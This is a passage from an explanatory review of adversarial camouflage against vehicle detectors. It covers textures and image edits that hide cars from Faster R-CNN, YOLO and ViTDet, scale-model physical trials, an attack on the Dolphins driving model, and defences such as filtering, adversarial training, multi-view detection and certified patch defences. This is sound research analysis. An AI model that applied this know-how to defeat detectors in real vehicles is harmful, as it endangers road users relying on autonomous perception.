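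The new attack was less successful from farther away, working 78 percent of the time at 5 metres and 56 percent at 10 metres. The overall success rate for planning is also 78 percent, so if the rates by distance are also for planning, the overall figure can't be an average of both distances and may come only from the closer views.

Kong and colleagues tested the texture only in simulation and acknowledge that it still succeeds mainly in white-box settings. They also scored the model's answers without measuring how a car's path changed. A complete driving system might correct a wrong recommendation from Dolphins, as the GPS rule did for steering in Wong and colleagues' tests.

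### Editing the vehicle in a photograph

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used no 3D model and instead trained an image generator to repaint vehicles directly in real photographs. The generator makes each vehicle look like its immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass in the countryside. One part of the loss preserves the vehicle's pattern of light and dark so that its shape stays recognisable, and another makes the detector treat the vehicle as background.

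On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, edits that matched the surroundings lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 85.6 to 15.0 percent and ViTDet's from 91.4 to 19.2. Without the adversarial part of the loss, the scores were 67.2 and 73.6. Blending a vehicle into its surroundings therefore makes it harder to detect, but most of the drop comes from optimising against the detector. Edits made for Faster R-CNN also transferred to YOLOv8, lowering its score from 90.7 to an average of 39.0 across both styles.

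These are larger drops than many car textures achieve, but the task is easier. The generator makes a separate pattern for each photograph, so each pattern has to work from only one viewpoint. It can also change every pixel of the vehicle, including the windows and tyres, which a painted texture would leave alone. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint, and can't separate the colour of the paint from the light falling on it. An edited photograph therefore isn't enough to work out how to paint the car.

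The experiment does show that the weakness extends beyond simulated cars. The detectors failed on real photographs of many vehicles, from boats to aeroplanes, when only the vehicle's appearance had changed.

### Scale models and real photographs

In physical trials, researchers have to reproduce a texture with real materials and photograph it with a real camera. The trials of *FCA*, DTA and JMOF all used scale models:

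| Attack | Object | Photographs | Plain model | Painted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FCA* | Toy car | 144 | YOLOv5 100, Faster R-CNN 88.9 | YOLOv5 65.3, Faster R-CNN 24.3 |
| DTA | 1:10 model | 10 places, 8 directions each | EfficientDet-D0 94, YOLOv4 96 | EfficientDet-D0 34, YOLOv4 61 |
| JMOF | 1:18 model | Number not given | No rate given | Attack success rate 66 to 73 |

The scores for *FCA* are percentages of correct detections, and those for DTA are average precisions in percent, so lower scores mean stronger attacks. For JMOF, a higher rate means a stronger attack.

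*FCA*'s trial has the most informative controls. *FCA* photographed the toy car in three surroundings, from eight directions and at three distances, described only as short, medium and long. It compared its own texture with the original DAS, which covers some of the panels, and with a version of DAS that covers the whole body. Faster R-CNN found the car in 65.3 percent of photographs with the original DAS. Extending DAS to the whole body lowered this to 43.1 percent, and *FCA*'s loss lowered it further, to 24.3 percent.

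The textures worked less well against YOLOv5. It detected the car in every photograph with the partial DAS texture, in 94.4 percent with the full DAS texture and in 65.3 percent with *FCA*. The margin of error for the *FCA* rate would be about 8 percentage points either way if the 144 photographs were independent. The true uncertainty is larger, because all the photographs show the same toy car in only three surroundings.

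DTA compared a painted model with a plain one at ten indoor and outdoor locations, keeping the distance and camera height similar. The texture had been optimised against EfficientDet-D0, so its drop from 94 to 34 is a white-box result, and YOLOv4's smaller drop is a transfer result. The physical trial did not include a model with a random pattern. In CARLA, a random pattern alone caused more than half of the drop on EfficientDet-D0, so unusual paint may also account for a good part of the physical drop.

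Liu and colleagues tested JMOF on a real object from various angles and distances and in different surroundings. The success rates were 65.7 percent on the training detectors, 72.8 percent on other convolutional detectors and 70.6 percent on other transformer-based ones. These are 9 to 11 points below the rates in the CARLA simulator, a small loss for a move to the physical world. But without a rate for the plain model, it is unclear how much of this success is due to the texture.

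Recent textures may perform similarly in physical tests. Lou and colleagues report that R-PGA lowered average precision by 6.12 percent more than the best competing method in the physical world, and by 6.56 percent more in simulation. If these are percentage points, a trial with only 144 photographs per texture couldn't reliably detect such a difference.

Fang and colleagues used a projector instead of paint to put the edited vehicle on a 3D-printed model, then photographed it with a phone. The detector's confidence was clearly lower than with an unedited projection. The researchers had lined up the phone with the projector, so the photograph shows the pattern from almost exactly the direction for which it was made. The test shows that the pattern still works through a real camera and after some change of colour, but it doesn't cover the many other directions from which a passing driver would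 see the car.

Scale models leave out some of the difficulties of a full-size car. A 1:18 model photographed from 1 metre fills about as much of the image as a real car at 18 metres, but its light passes through only 1 metre of air, so fog and rain have much less effect. A real car also has larger panels with gaps between them, and it may be dirty or wet. The trials are therefore better evidence about printing and camera errors than about how such a texture would perform on a road.

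### Filtering the image and retraining the detector

The simplest defence is to process the image before it reaches the detector. Fang and colleagues tried two standard filters on their edited COCO photographs, one that removes noise and one that smooths surfaces while keeping edges sharp. These are average precisions in percent for the edits that matched the surroundings:

| Images | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
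|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 85.6 | 91.4 |
| Edited, no filter | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| Edited, noise removed | 29.8 | 36.4 |
| Edited, smoothed | 21.4 | 25.5 |

The better filter restored about a fifth of the lost precision on Faster R-CNN and slightly more on ViTDet. Fang and colleagues attribute the weak effect to their edits altering the vehicle's overall appearance and not depending on fine noise. Many car textures should resist such filters for the same reason, since attackers penalise fine noise so that the pattern still works when printed and seen from a distance. The table has no scores for filtered original photographs, so it doesn't show how much the filters would harm normal detection. Fang and colleagues also didn't adapt the attack to the filters, but an attacker who knew about them could include them in the optimisation.

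Another defence is adversarial training, which means training the detector on attacked images with the correct labels. For textures, the aim is

min over θ: E [ max over T: L_det(f_θ(R(T, P))) ]

where θ stands for the detector's weights, L_det is its ordinary training loss, and the average is over objects and cameras P. The inner step looks for a texture that makes the detector fail, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the detector recognises the object anyway. After each adjustment the old textures may no longer be the most harmful ones, so the inner step has to start again.

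Repeating the optimisation takes a lot of computation, because 100 textures made in the same way as *RAUCA*'s would need about 20 million views. A developer could shorten each optimisation, but the detector would then train against weaker attacks.

Another risk is that the detector learns only its training examples, as Alcorn and colleagues' retrained classifier largely did with misleading poses. Their experiment changed poses, not colours, so we can't infer from it how well a detector trained on some textures would handle others. A convincing test would need textures, cars and camera paths that were not used in training.

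Training on randomly painted cars would take much less computation, because it needs no inner optimisation. The random-noise results in ALLUDE suggest that it might help, since DETR missed a randomly coloured car at night and in heavy fog without any attack. Such training would be less likely to stop a texture like RAUCA, which outperformed random noise on every camera path.

### Taking a second look

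*Embodied Active Defense* counters adversarial patches by moving the camera to look at a suspicious object from another side. This can take the patch out of view or distort its pattern, while the rest of the object stays visible. A texture that covers the whole surface is harder to avoid this way, because every new view shows more of it.

ALLUDE's camera paths still suggest some benefit from using several views. No texture hid the car completely on any path with a moving camera, and most did no better than random noise. If a detector finds a painted car in half of all views, and the views are independent, the chance of missing it in five views is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent. But neighbouring views are very similar, so the detector tends to fail on several in a row. Five frames from the fixed, raised camera would not have helped against *RAUCA*, which hid the car from that position in every kind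 of weather.

The second view therefore has to differ enough from the first. A camera fixed to a pole sees the front, side and rear of a passing car in turn, so software that combines detections over time could get some of the same benefit. A self-driving car has less time, because it may have to brake for a parked car before its camera can see that car from another side.

### Guarantees against small patches

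Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, provided that the adversarial pattern is no larger than a certain size. One such defence makes many copies of the image and blanks out a different area in each, choosing the areas so that any patch up to the assumed size is completely covered in at least one copy. It then runs the detector on every copy and reports an object if there is a detection in any of them.

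Suppose the car fills a box of 100 × 50 pixels and the defence assumes a patch no larger than its 32 × 32 pixel window. The window hides at most about a fifth of the box. If the detector can find the unpatched car wherever the window is placed, the attacker can't hide the car with a patch of this size, because whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is, the window covers it completely in one copy of the image, and the detector finds the car in that copy.

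This argument fails for a texture that covers the whole car. With the same window, every copy still contains about four fifths of the pattern, so no copy is free of the attack. Enlarging the window can't extend the guarantee to these textures, because a window large enough to hide the whole texture would also hide the car from the detector.

The defence might still happen to work against a particular texture, for example if the attack depends on a small part of the bonnet that one of the windows covers. The guarantee could also still hold for other objects in the scene. If a distant painted car fits inside a window, it counts as a small patch, and the guarantee can still cover the detection of a pedestrian standing beside it.
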